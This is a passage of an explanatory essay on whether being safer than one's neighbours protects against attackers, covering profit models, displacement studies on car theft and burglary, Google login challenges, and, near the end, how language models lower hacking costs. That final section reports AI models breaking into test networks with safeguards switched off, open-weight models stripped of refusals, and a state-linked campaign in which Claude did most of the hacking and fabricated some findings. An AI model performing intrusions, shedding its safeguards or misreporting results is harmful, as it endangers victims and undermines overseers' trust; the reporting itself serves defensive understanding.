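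In the charges against Park, prosecutors say his group also sent malicious emails around the same time to a cinema chain, which CyberScoop's *U.S. charges North Korean hacker over Sony, WannaCry incidents* identifies as AMC Theaters, and to a British company that was making a drama about a nuclear scientist held prisoner in North Korea. An attacker can therefore have several targets without treating any of them as a substitute for another. Even if the British company had been very easy to break into, hacking it wouldn't have stopped *The Interview*, so its weak security wouldn't have protected Sony.

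### How much your neighbours save you

The point at which neighbours stop helping can be worked out with a simple rule and some invented numbers. An attacker can expect to gain

pV − c

from a target, where p is his chance of success, V is what the target's asset is worth to him and c is the cost of the attack. This is Herley's profit condition applied to one target. Assume that the attacker has time for one attack and chooses the target with the highest expected gain.

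Let p be 0.5 throughout. Ordinary firms hold assets worth $100,000 and cost $20,000 to attack, so the attacker expects to make 0.5 × $100,000 − $20,000 = $30,000 from any of them. If one ordinary firm raises the cost of attacking it slightly above $20,000, he does better by attacking another. Without neighbours, the firm would have to raise that cost to $50,000 to deter him. Its neighbours therefore reduce the attack cost needed to deter him by $30,000, or 60 percent.

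Now suppose a firm's asset is worth $10 million to the attacker. Half of that is $5 million, so attacking this firm is more profitable than attacking an ordinary one until the attack costs more than $4.97 million, and it stops being profitable at $5 million. Having neighbours still reduces the attack cost the firm must impose by $30,000, but that is only 0.6 percent of the $5 million it would need without them.

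| Value of the asset | Cost at which the attacker prefers a neighbour | Cost at which the attack makes no profit | Share the neighbours save |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 | 60% |
| $1 million | $470,000 | $500,000 | 6% |
| $10 million | $4.97 million | $5 million | 0.6% |
| $100 million | $49.97 million | $50 million | 0.06% |

In general, if b is the attacker's best alternative, meaning the profit he could make from the next most attractive target, he will leave you alone once

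c > pV − b

With no other targets, you would need c > pV. Having neighbours lowers that threshold by b, the value of the attacker's best alternative. This reduction doesn't grow when your asset becomes more valuable.

A thousand ordinary neighbours help the rich firm no more than one does, because the attacker can make only $30,000 from any of them. But suppose a second firm also has an asset worth $10 million and costs $1 million to attack. The attacker can expect to make $4 million from it, so the first firm is safe once attacking it costs more than $1 million. Having the second firm as a neighbour therefore saves the first 80 percent of the $5 million.

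The figure of 0.6 percent also depends on how the firm defends itself. The firm could leave the cost of the attack at $20,000 and instead reduce the attacker's chance of success. He would then prefer an ordinary firm once his chance fell below 0.5 percent, and he would make no profit from attacking this one below 0.2 percent. Getting from 0.5 to 0.2 may be expensive, so the neighbours' help could be worth more than the table suggests. Even so, the neighbours don't help until the firm is a hundred times harder to break into than they are.

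The assumption that the attacker has time for only one attack matters more. Suppose he is short of money rather than time, and there are plenty of ordinary firms. With $2 million he could attack a hundred of them and expect a profit of $3 million. If an attack on the rich firm also costs $2 million, he can expect the same profit. The rich firm only has to raise the cost of attacking it above $2 million to send him elsewhere. Its neighbours reduce the attack cost it needs to impose by 60 percent, the same share as for an ordinary firm.

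An attacker who wants money can rob many easier targets instead of one rich one, because small sums add up. But a hundred stolen customer lists don't add up to the design of a missile, and breaking into a hundred other companies wouldn't have stopped Sony's film. So even if you own something very valuable, your neighbours still matter unless the attacker can manage only a few attacks or wants something he can't put together from smaller thefts.

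### Other ways to lose your neighbours' protection

If the attacker wants something that only you have, every other target is worth nothing to him, so b is zero. You then have to make the attack cost more than pV. It may be hard to put a dollar value on V when the motive is revenge or national pride, but the attacker still can't spend more than he has. If his budget is B, the cost only has to exceed the lower of pV and B.

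Being safer than your neighbours also stops helping if the attacker can hit every profitable target at once. He attacks everyone for whom pV − c is above zero, much as a worm tries every address on the internet. This attacker is an opportunist and may never have heard of you, but only your absolute security protects you from him.

In 2023, for example, CISA (2023), the American government's cybersecurity agency, and the FBI warned that the ransomware gang CL0P had reportedly begun to exploit a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a program that organisations use to send files. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that the two agencies expected widespread exploitation because the gang was working so quickly and easily, and that the University System of Georgia might be among the victims. Companies that usually installed updates faster than their rivals got no benefit from that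 at first, because nobody outside the gang seems to have known about the flaw. It didn't threaten companies that didn't use the program, whatever their neighbours did.

As with the bulk attacks that Florêncio and Herley describe, careless neighbours can make things worse for you because they help to pay for the attack. Suppose that finding a flaw in a program costs a gang $1 million and each victim brings in $10,000. The gang needs more than 100 victims to make a profit, and it may not find them if most of the program's users have good protection. In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, Schechter and Smith (2003) modelled thieves who use a single vulnerability against many installations, and showed how organisations can protect themselves better by helping to protect each other.

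A company can also become a target because it is a route to somebody else. In March 2011 the security company RSA disclosed that hackers had stolen information about SecurID, its system of login tokens, about 40 million of which were in use. On 2 June RSA confirmed that somebody had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on Lockheed Martin, the American weapons manufacturer. Finextra's *RSA offers to replace all SecurID tokens following corporate hack attacks* (2011) prints a letter sent to customers later that month, in which RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, wrote that the hackers' most likely motive had been to get something they could use to go after defence secrets.

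RSA could hardly have protected itself by being a less attractive target than other security companies, because the attackers needed the company whose tokens their real target used. Pixel Envy's *Inside the 2011 RSA Breach* quotes a *Wired* article in which the security researcher Mikko Hypponen draws the lesson that attackers who can't break into their target will break into the technology it uses. If that happened here, Lockheed's good defences did make the attackers move on, but only to a supplier that could help them attack Lockheed again.

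By this rule, a supplier can badly misjudge its own position if it looks only at its own balance sheet. Suppose it looks like one of the ordinary firms and costs $20,000 to attack. But an attacker who gets in can use what he finds to attack the $10 million firm for $1 million instead of $5 million, still with an even chance of success. He can expect to make $4 million from that second attack. He has a 50 percent chance of getting that far, so attacking the supplier is worth $2 million to him, less the $20,000 cost, even if he ignores everything the supplier itself owns. For him to prefer an ordinary firm, the supplier would have to make itself cost $1.97 million to attack.

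Finally, relative security disappears when everybody improves together. If all the ordinary firms raise the cost of attacking them from $20,000 to $40,000, the attacker's profit from each falls from $30,000 to $10,000, but he has no more reason than before to pass over any one of them for another. The money isn't wasted, because once an attack costs $50,000 it stops being profitable, and every firm is safe from this attacker whatever its neighbours do. This makes little difference to the firm with the $10 million asset, because attacking an ordinary firm instead would have earned the attacker only $30,000.

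### If the expert always gets in

Schneier's standard of absolute security may seem impossible to meet. In the Sony essay he writes that experts whom companies hire to attack their own networks always get in, and that "all networks are vulnerable" to a sufficiently skilled, funded and motivated attacker. In the 2015 talk he said that against such an adversary "our defences don't work, period". Mark, a reader of the 2011 post, called trying to prevent these attacks a fool's errand. If only absolute security counts and nobody can have it, a company might as well match its neighbours and hope that nobody targets it.

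But it is true by definition that a *sufficiently* skilled and funded attacker gets in. A company needs to know how much skill and money is sufficient, and it can change that amount. The cost that would stop a given attacker is finite. In the example, a cost of $5 million would stop a thief who wanted money from attacking the rich firm. Schneier himself says that good security makes many attacks harder, costlier and riskier, and that it may completely protect you against people who aren't skilled enough. The hired experts, who don't risk prison as real attackers do, show that breaking into a typical company costs too little to stop an expert, but not that this must be true of every company.

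The Sony case doesn't show that absolute security was out of reach. Schneier found it weird that people could seriously debate whether the attackers were "a couple of guys" or a state with a budget of $20 billion. If a couple of guys could have done it, Sony's defences were far weaker than those that only a state could breach.

Lockheed Martin is a better test, because it spent heavily on stopping this kind of attacker. In a Lockheed paper, *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) argued that the usual tools were insufficient against well-resourced groups whose campaigns last for years. They proposed treating an attack as a chain of seven steps, from researching the victim to carrying off the data. Chandra McMahon, then Lockheed's security chief, explained in an interview quoted in the IAPP's *In-depth on Incident Response* (2011) that the defender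 can stop an attack at any step, because the attacker has to get all seven right. A spy has to find the data he wants and get it out as well as break in, so the old saying that an attacker only has to succeed once applies only to breaking in.

Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013) describes an intrusion into Lockheed's network a few months after the RSA breach. The intruder logged in with a business partner's valid credentials, including the partner's SecurID token. "We almost missed it," said Steve Adegbite, the company's director of cybersecurity, whose team first took the intruder for a new person in the department. The intruder then set off alarms by trying to take out, in stages, data unrelated to the partner's work. Lockheed's systems refuse information even to people who have logged in properly if they have no valid reason to see it. Adegbite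 said the intruder left with nothing.

That is the company's own account of its success. It also seems to conflict with a 2011 statement, quoted in Dark Reading's *Lockheed Martin Suffers Massive Cyberattack*, that Lockheed's team had detected an attack "almost immediately". Lockheed faced at least two attempts around that time, so the accounts may concern different ones.

Some outside support comes from American prosecutors, who say that the group they blame for the Sony attack also sent malicious emails to Lockheed's employees in 2016 and 2017, some posing as messages from recruiters at rival contractors, but failed to get in. If the prosecutors are right, much the same attackers got past Sony's defences but not Lockheed's. This is only one comparison, and the group may have tried harder at Sony, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that no defence works against a state.

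The same rule covers prevention, detection and limits on damage. Catching an intruder before he gets the data out lowers p, even if he always gets in. Keeping less that is worth stealing lowers V. Halving the value of the $10 million asset halves the cost the firm has to impose, from $5 million to $2.5 million. Schneier recommends this mixture. He thinks Sony could have left much less information exposed and should have noticed the attackers far sooner. Employees did cut off one transfer of data by pulling the plug when they saw a skull and crossbones on a screen. Schneier considers it the hackers' mistake to have put up the picture before they finished downloading.

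O'Gorman compared this approach to the way shops accept and budget for some shoplifting, while protecting the important goods better. That is reasonable if each loss is small. A company whose whole value lies in one secret can't budget for losing it, and cutting off a thief's access doesn't help once he has a full copy. Watching for stolen data also doesn't help much against someone who only wants to wreck the computers. The attack on Sony included that kind of damage.

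The objection is stronger as a point about measurement. A company can find out roughly what its neighbours spend on security and spend a little more, but it usually can't find out the budget of an attacker it has never heard of. In Sony's case, the American government took about three weeks just to name the attacker. Schneier admitted in the talk that "we don't know what 'good enough' security looks like". This helps explain why companies keep comparing themselves with each other even when the comparison doesn't protect them. Lockheed could justify a defence costing millions because it knew spies wanted what it had, and Adegbite said the system made sense only for companies that expect this kind of attacker.

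A company may also decide that absolute security would cost more than the company itself stands to lose, while other people bear much of the loss. Schneier thought the worst invasion of privacy at Sony was that of ordinary employees, whose gossip, medical problems and love lives were exposed to their friends and relatives. The employees had no say in how much the company spent to protect them. He doubted markets would fix this and wanted governments to make organisations protect other people's data properly.

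## Do attackers move on when a target is hardened?

Behm, arguing for two-factor login, and Schneier, describing the Home Depot hackers, both assume that a thief who meets good security will rob somebody else. Economists and criminologists have tested this assumption for car theft and burglary, and Google has published some figures on account hijackers.

When a target becomes too hard, an attacker can rob somebody else, which criminologists call displacement, or give up. You are equally safe either way, but if he robs your neighbour, you may have had only relative security, whereas if he gives up, you had enough absolute security against him. In the joke about the bear, displacement is total, so the less displacement there is in real life, the less well the joke describes it.

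Comparing people who have protection with people who don't isn't enough to measure its effects, because those who expect burglars are more likely to buy alarms. Vollaard and van Ours (2011) report in *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?* that most studies find more burglary in homes with alarms, and that they knew of no study showing that alarms reduce it. Better studies use cases where something other than fear of burglary determined who got the protection.

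### Hidden transmitters in cars

Lojack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports the car stolen, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow the signal. Nothing on the outside of the car shows that it has a transmitter, so a thief can't tell which cars have one.

Lojack went on sale in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 American markets by the end of 1994. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply where it was available, while the rates of other crimes hardly changed. Thieves therefore don't seem to have switched to burglary. NBER's summary of the research, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), gives their estimate that every three Lojacks installed in a central city prevented one theft a year. It also reports that car theft in Boston had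 fallen by 50 percent since Lojack arrived, but that figure includes the effects of other changes in the city.

A Lojack deters theft of every car in the area equally, so the car it is in is no less likely to be stolen than the others. The owner benefits because the police recover 95 percent of stolen cars that have one, compared with about 60 percent of stolen cars in general, and recover them in better condition.

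A few transmitters can have a large effect because many stolen cars go to "chop shops", workshops that strip them for parts. Suppose that 3 percent of cars have a transmitter and that a workshop takes in 50 stolen cars a year. The chance that at least one has a transmitter is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78 percent, and one is enough to lead the police there. In Los Angeles alone, Lojack had led to the breakup of 53 such workshops.

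### When thieves know which cars to avoid

In Mexico, thieves did know which cars had Lojack. From 2001, Ford fitted it free to certain new models sold in four states, which contain Mexico City and Guadalajara, and its dealers advertised this in local media. The same models had no Lojack in other states. Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' records from 1999 to 2004 to compare thefts before and after the programme began, allowing for the trend in each state.

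Thefts of the protected cars fell by 48 percent, from an average of 247 a year to 128. Thefts of the same models in states without Lojack rose by 52 percent, or about 22 cars a year. So about 18 percent of the thefts that Lojack prevented happened in other states instead. The rise was greatest in the nearest of these states, within about 320 kilometres, where the risk of theft for those models rose by 156 percent. Farther away, any rise was too small to distinguish from chance.

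Thieves did not clearly switch to other models. Gonzalez-Navarro thinks this is because they were supplying a market in spare parts, and someone who needs a door for a Ford Windstar can't use one from a different model. A thief who wanted Windstar parts would therefore steal an unprotected Windstar in the next state, which might be hundreds of kilometres away, rather than a different model parked beside a protected Windstar.

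The 18 percent figure may be too low. Thieves took an average of 3,873 cars of other models a year in the Lojack states before the programme, so another hundred would have been hard to detect. The estimated change in those thefts is a fall of 298 a year with a standard error of 236, which gives a 95 percent range from a fall of about 760 to a rise of about 165. A rise of 165 would exceed the 119 thefts that Lojack prevented. The study gives good evidence that some thefts moved to the same models elsewhere, but it can't rule out that many of the others moved to different models nearby.

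Ford paid for the first year of the recovery service. After that, customers had to pay about $100 a year to keep it, and only 60 percent did. Thieves couldn't tell from the outside which cars still had it. Theft of these cars was 51 percent lower in the first year and still 44 percent lower in the second, so the customers who didn't renew seem to have kept most of the protection.

### Burglars and better locks

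Since 1 January 1999, new homes in the Netherlands have needed certified burglar-resistant locks, windows and doors to get a building permit. Vollaard and van Ours used national crime surveys from 2005 to 2008 to compare 6,873 people in homes completed between 1993 and 2000 with 2,911 people in homes completed between 2001 and 2005. They estimate that the rule reduced the yearly risk of burglary in new homes from 1.1 to 0.8 percent, a fall of 26 percent. Few buyers knew about the rule, so the fall is unlikely to be due to cautious people choosing newer homes.

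The study found no evidence that burglars moved to older homes, or that they stole from cars or took bicycles instead. But burglars don't seem to have avoided the new homes either. Over two years, 4.32 percent of households in the older group suffered a burglary or an attempted one, against 4.12 percent in the newer group. In the older group, 2.17 percent had only an attempt, against 2.51 percent in the newer group. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Regulation of Built-In Home Security (Netherlands)* notes that the effect on attempts was not significant.

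So it looks as though burglars kept trying the new homes and failed more often. The locks worked by keeping burglars out, which is absolute security, even though burglars are the standard example of criminals who go next door. Going next door wouldn't have helped them much, because about 95 percent of Dutch homes are built in batches of 20 or more, so a new home's neighbours usually had the same locks. A single well-protected house on a street of poorly protected homes might push more burglaries onto its neighbours than these estates did.

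The finding about older homes is also less certain than the 26 percent fall. In an earlier version of *Does Regulation of Built-in Security Reduce Crime?*, the same economists thought burglars avoided older homes right beside the new ones, which would mean the locks protected the neighbours too. But they called the evidence of harm to older homes in general "ambiguous".

An engine immobiliser is an electronic device that stops a thief from starting a car without its key. The European Union made it compulsory in new cars from 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) estimates that it halved the risk of car theft in the Netherlands on average between 1995 and 2008. This estimate accounts for thefts that moved to cars without the device, so displacement can't have cancelled out the benefit.

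### How often crime moves

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes crimes harder to commit in particular places, for example with better locks or lighting. In 102 of the evaluations, they could check for displacement or for its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls among people the measure didn't cover. They found displacement in 26 percent of their 574 checks and diffusion in 27 percent.

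Each project was checked between five and six times on average, perhaps once for nearby streets and once for other kinds of crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded only whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and it recommends treating the numbers as a general guide. The results therefore don't show that a quarter of prevented crime moves elsewhere. An evaluator who checks only the surrounding streets will also miss a burglar who drives across town. Still, the Center concludes from the research that displacement is the exception, and that when it happens it tends to be smaller than the gains.

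One possible explanation is that a lot of crime depends on a convenient opportunity. The European Crime Prevention Network (EUCPN) paper *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) gives the example of an industrial area that is deserted after closing time. If the owners put up a fence, fit good locks and install automatic lights, many offenders can be expected to go home rather than look for another target.

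The joke about the bear is therefore a poor description of most burglary and car theft. Some thieves move to an easier victim, especially one who owns the same thing, but protection seems to prevent more crime than it shifts to other victims. Much of what people call being safer than the neighbours is probably just being secure enough to stop thieves who won't make much effort, however secure the neighbours are.

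### A good purchase for you and a bad one for the street

Even partial displacement affects whether a precaution is worth its cost to society as a whole. Vollaard and van Ours credit the economists Charles Clotfelter (1978) and Steven Shavell (1991) with the point that a precaution may be wasteful for society if it merely diverts crime to people who haven't taken the precaution.

Suppose a lock costs you k a year and reduces your expected losses from burglary by B. A share d of the burglaries it prevents at your house happens to other people instead, and they lose as much from each as you would have. Then

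your gain = B − k

society's gain = (1 − d) × B − k

If a lock costs $100 and saves you $150 in burglary losses, you gain $50 whatever happens to your neighbours. If all the burglaries it prevents move to their houses, they lose the $150 you saved, and the street is $100 worse off. If only 18 percent move, as with the Mexican car thefts, the street gains $23. It breaks even when a third move. The burglaries that move also give your neighbours more reason to buy the same lock, which may send the burglar back to you.

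Hidden protection can make d negative, because it also reduces crime against other people. According to NBER, a Lojack's buyer and insurer together get less than 10 percent of its total benefit. Ayres and Levitt estimate that in high-crime areas, the benefit to society of one more Lojack has been fifteen times its cost. People will buy too few of them, since most of the benefit goes to strangers.

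This suggests that people will buy too much visible protection and too little hidden protection. The Mexican case doesn't quite fit, because the advertised Lojack greatly reduced the risk to the owner's own car, at no extra charge for the first year, yet the protected models gained no market share. Ford ended the programme in 2006. Car buyers may not have known how well Lojack worked, or may not have worried much about theft.

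When protection is visible, a rule that covers everyone can avoid the waste if the locks keep burglars out, as the Dutch ones did.

### Hijacking Google accounts

When a login looks suspicious, for example because it comes from an unfamiliar country, Google asks for further proof that the user owns the account. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, measured how often this stopped real hijackers in the spring of 2018. They studied 300,000 challenges issued to automated bots, which try stolen or guessed passwords on a huge scale, 50,867 issued to phishers who had tricked people into giving up their passwords, and 453 issued to attackers who had singled out particular people. The table gives the share of challenges that the attackers failed.

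| Challenge | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tap "yes" on your phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Enter a code from a text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Give your recovery phone number | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Say where you last logged in | 100% | 10% | too few cases |

Google can stop a bot just by asking where you last logged in, because the bot doesn't have the answer. A phisher can ask you the same question on his fake page, and he gives Google the right answer nine times out of ten. Text message codes work much better, but targeted attackers still get past them 24 percent of the time, six times as often as phishers. Doerfler and colleagues put the difference down to better tools and more time for each victim.

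A targeted attacker can also try again. The 453 challenges were spread over 214 accounts, or about two per account. If an attacker faces two text message challenges and the outcomes are independent, he has a 42 percent chance of passing at least one. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019), a Google post, describes criminals who offer to break into a single account for about $750. If the victim doesn't fall for the first email, these criminals may keep trying for more than a month. Google estimates that only one user in a million faces this level of risk.

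Even these attackers sometimes gave up, after between one and twelve challenges. A hacker earning $750 for a job loses money if he spends $1,000 worth of time on it, however much his client wants the account. He can move on to another client, even though the client won't accept a different victim.

A security key, a small device that a user plugs in or taps to log in, did better still. It checks that the website is the real one, so a fake page can't collect anything useful. Thomas and Moscicki report that no user who relied exclusively on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation. This evidence is thin, since the paper includes only two targeted attacks on accounts with keys. Keys also don't stop an attacker from getting the data another way. But the result suggests that complete protection against one method of attack can be quite cheap.

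Doerfler and colleagues could study only attackers whom Google already knew about. Because there were few targeted cases, the margin of error is 6 points either way for the 76 percent figure, 9 for the 90 percent figure and 20 for the recovery phone number. They recorded whether a hijacker failed but not whom he attacked next, so the study can't measure displacement.

It did find that only about 20 percent of 400,000 Google accounts whose valid passwords had been stolen had any new login activity in the following weeks. Bulk phishers may have been saving the passwords or may have wanted them for other websites. But the figure also fits Herley's view that thieves have more passwords than they can use. If he is right, a phisher who meets a difficult challenge loses very little by trying the next account.

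### Who gets targeted email

Most people never face the attackers in the last column of the table. Lee (2012) wrote that the vast majority of internet users will never be sent a targeted attack, and that anyone who is sent one presumably has something that attracted an attacker's attention.

In *Are You at Risk?* (2015), Thonnard, Bilge and colleagues looked for characteristics associated with being targeted, using a method doctors use to look for the causes of a disease. They compared 3,183 organisations that had received at least one targeted email with 15,915 that had received only ordinary malicious software. For each characteristic, they calculated an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the characteristic is more common among the targeted organisations and below 1 if it is less common.

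The ratio was 22.6 for organisations in national security and international affairs, 4.1 for metal mining, 2.7 for banks, 0.6 for legal services and 0.2 for specialist building contractors. The highest figure is very uncertain, with a 95 percent range from about 5 to 56. The general pattern isn't surprising, because attackers pick organisations for what they do, and a government department can't change what it does to avoid them.

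Size seemed to matter even more, with an odds ratio of 27 for organisations with more than 5,000 people and 0.85 for those with 250 or fewer. But this doesn't show that each employee of a large firm is in more danger. The large organisations have at least twenty times as many inboxes as the small ones, so they would be much more likely to get at least one targeted email even if attackers chose names at random.

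Thonnard and colleagues then found that about 71 percent of the largest organisations in their sample received a targeted email in the first three months of 2014. Only about 6 percent were newly targeted organisations from the comparison group, so about two-thirds had been targeted in 2013 and were targeted again, although a mail filter had blocked the earlier emails. Different attackers may have sent the later ones, so this doesn't prove that the same attackers came back. But attackers in general clearly didn't leave these organisations alone after the earlier emails were blocked.

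They also compared people within 82 of the organisations, using LinkedIn profiles. Support staff had an odds ratio of 3.5, compared with 1.8 for directors and 1.5 for executives. An attacker who wants to get into a particular company may still look for the easiest target inside it. If so, an executive's caution may only divert the attack to an assistant with access to the same email, which would also be displacement but would not protect the company.

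None of this tells us whether good security puts targeted attackers off, because the study didn't measure how well protected the organisations were.

### From burglars to programs

A burglar can be in only one house at a time and risks arrest at each one. How far the burglary studies apply to hackers depends on whether hackers face similar limits.

Blocking a bot that tries every account, or a worm that tries every address, doesn't divert it to your neighbour, because it would have tried your neighbour anyway. Your precaution leaves your neighbour no worse off, so none of it is wasted in Clotfelter and Shavell's sense.

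Other hackers have to spend time on each victim. A hacker who has broken into a hundred companies with an automated tool may have the staff to extort only five of them, and he will presumably choose the five that look easiest and richest. Like a burglar, he can be displaced, probably more easily. Displaced car thefts in Mexico were concentrated within a few hundred kilometres because thieves have to travel to the car, whereas a hacker can switch to a company on another continent without travelling. Low displacement among burglars is therefore weak evidence that hackers of this kind would give up.

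Hidden protection may also deter hackers less than it deters car thieves. Lojack frightened thieves because picking the wrong car could bring the police to the workshop, and the arrest rate was three times as high for stolen cars with the device as for those without it. A bot that picks the wrong Google account just tries another one. Hidden protection deters an attacker only if he loses something by picking the wrong target. He might if he has spent a lot of money finding an unknown flaw in a program. If he uses it on a company that is secretly watching for such things, the company can report the flaw, and once the maker fixes it, he can't use it on any other victims.

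Hackers can also share what they learn much more easily than burglars can. A burglar who works out how to open a Dutch window still has to visit each house, and so does anyone he teaches. Someone who writes a program to get round text message codes can sell it to thousands of criminals. Phishers already passed 4 percent of text message challenges, probably by using fake pages that relayed the code while it was still valid. The Dutch locks still worked years after builders fitted them, but a login challenge could become much less effective within months. Doerfler and colleagues warn that their figures are only a snapshot of what attackers could do in 2018.

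## Has AI made it cheap to target everyone?

Ordinary people have mostly escaped targeted attacks because an attacker would have to spend hours on each person. In May 2025, Nicholas Carlini of the AI developer Anthropic and seven colleagues argued in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would soon remove this protection.

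### Deep or wide

They argue that until now an attacker could go deep, putting a lot of work into one valuable target such as a bank, or go wide, using the same attack on millions of people, but almost never both. Going wide limits the attacker to things that nearly everybody has. Ransomware is popular because almost everyone wants their files back. But most victims probably have something they would pay more to protect, such as a secret affair. An attacker could find it by reading all their messages, but this would usually cost him more than he could make.

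The paper measures an attack by

value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − development cost

where an exploit is a way of using a flaw to break in, and the development cost includes finding the flaw. An LLM can raise the profit per exploit by working out what each victim would pay most for. It can also lower the development cost, which matters to people who rely on unpopular software. Suppose a program has 1,000 users, each worth $5 to a thief, and finding a flaw in it takes $10,000 worth of an expert's time. The thief would lose $5,000. If an LLM finds the flaw for $100, he makes $4,900, although the program is no weaker than before and has no more users.

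LLMs make mistakes, but Carlini and colleagues point out that these cost a thief very little. If one exploit in ten fails because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the thief loses a tenth of his income.

They describe part of this as "targeted attacks at scale", which is slightly confusing because the attacker they have in mind is an opportunist. He tailors the blackmail to the victim, but would just as readily have blackmailed somebody else. They explicitly leave out attackers who are after a few specific people.

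### What it cost in 2025

Carlini and colleagues tested the idea on half a million emails that 150 employees of the energy company Enron had sent or received. An LLM found over 600 passwords, and over 95 percent of the items it flagged were passwords. Older scanning tools found about 300, and just under 70 percent of the items they flagged were passwords. The LLM cost $60 to $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the older method. They calculate that the extra cost is worth paying if a password is worth more than 40 cents. They add that people emailed passwords much more often then, so a modern inbox would yield fewer.

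The older tools can't look for blackmail material. Carlini and colleagues gave a stronger model every email that each employee had sent or received and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. It correctly inferred that one man was having an affair with a colleague. Doing this for all 150 employees would have cost several thousand dollars. If the total were $3,000, reading each person's emails, more than 3,000 on average, would cost $20. Klara, the criminal in Herley's example who works by hand for the minimum wage, would need about nine hours to read that many at ten seconds each, which comes to $67 in wages.

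They also paid $270 to have a model check 200 little-used browser add-ons for flaws. It reported 54, of which 19 were real and three were serious. That is $90 per serious flaw, plus the time people spent checking the reports. They thought this was still too expensive for criminals, because even companies with millions of users pay an average reward of only $501 for flaws of this type in their websites. They expected falling prices to change that. A small model from 2024 was already better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4, for less than a hundredth of the price.

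*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, August 2025) describes a laboratory prototype in which an LLM runs an entire ransomware attack by itself, including writing a ransom note that refers to the victim's files. Raz and colleagues estimate that a complete run costs about $0.70 at commercial prices. Ransomware gangs had preferred large victims, who paid more than $2 million on average, but Raz and colleagues think automation will make smaller victims worth attacking.

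The 70 cents covers only the middle of the attack, though. The prototype starts on a computer the attacker has already broken into. It doesn't try to evade security software, spread to other machines, negotiate with the victim or collect the money. Herley argued that much of a thief's cost comes after the break-in, and the prototype doesn't reduce the cost of laundering the ransom.

### How good the models have become

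Carlini and colleagues expected LLMs to help criminals who want to attack many people cheaply, but to be of little use to spies, who can afford human experts. They based this on the assumption that LLMs were worse than experts at finding and exploiting flaws, which was out of date within a year.

In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It reported that the Anthropic model succeeded 73 percent of the time at expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The model also took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

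A month later, a newer version of the same model managed it in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete with 80 percent success, counted in the time an expert would need. In February it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and the newest models have exceeded that trend. The figures for long tasks are uncertain because only six of AISI's exercises take an expert eight hours or more.

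Those networks were weak, and nobody was defending them. AISI built one with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into it in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the cost of a typical run at $429 for the first model and $168 for the second, which took about 15 hours. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

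The $168 attack was on a simulated network, and attacking a real company may cost more. If it didn't, an attack would be worth trying on almost any business. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows's own protections. Security software was running, but no person or AI was there to respond to an intrusion. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or that it can evade a capable security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

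*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, gave the model 100 percent for finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 52 percent for evading detection, against 51 for Sol, and had no success against fully hardened targets. The models seem to be improving much faster at breaking in than at staying unnoticed.

OpenAI reserves its "Critical" rating for a model that can either exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. It treated Astra as having reached this level when preparing the model's release. Nicholas Butts, a Microsoft official, said in an October 2026 interview for NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* that AI was still not a better hacker than the best human. Both assessments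 may be right, but most companies have never had to defend themselves against the best human hackers.

Criminals may not be able to use the best models for attacks, because developers train them to refuse. But anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that these models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on AISI's tests, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Open-weight models are also much cheaper to run. A developer's refusals therefore protect ordinary companies for several months, if the gap stays as it is.

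### Break-ins that AI mostly carried out

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had used its Claude model against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The company estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The hackers succeeded only "in a small number of cases", according to The Independent's *Anthropic warns of AI-driven hacking campaign linked to China*. Some of Claude's findings were fabricated, and the hackers had to check all of them, according to a passage of Anthropic's report in Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*.

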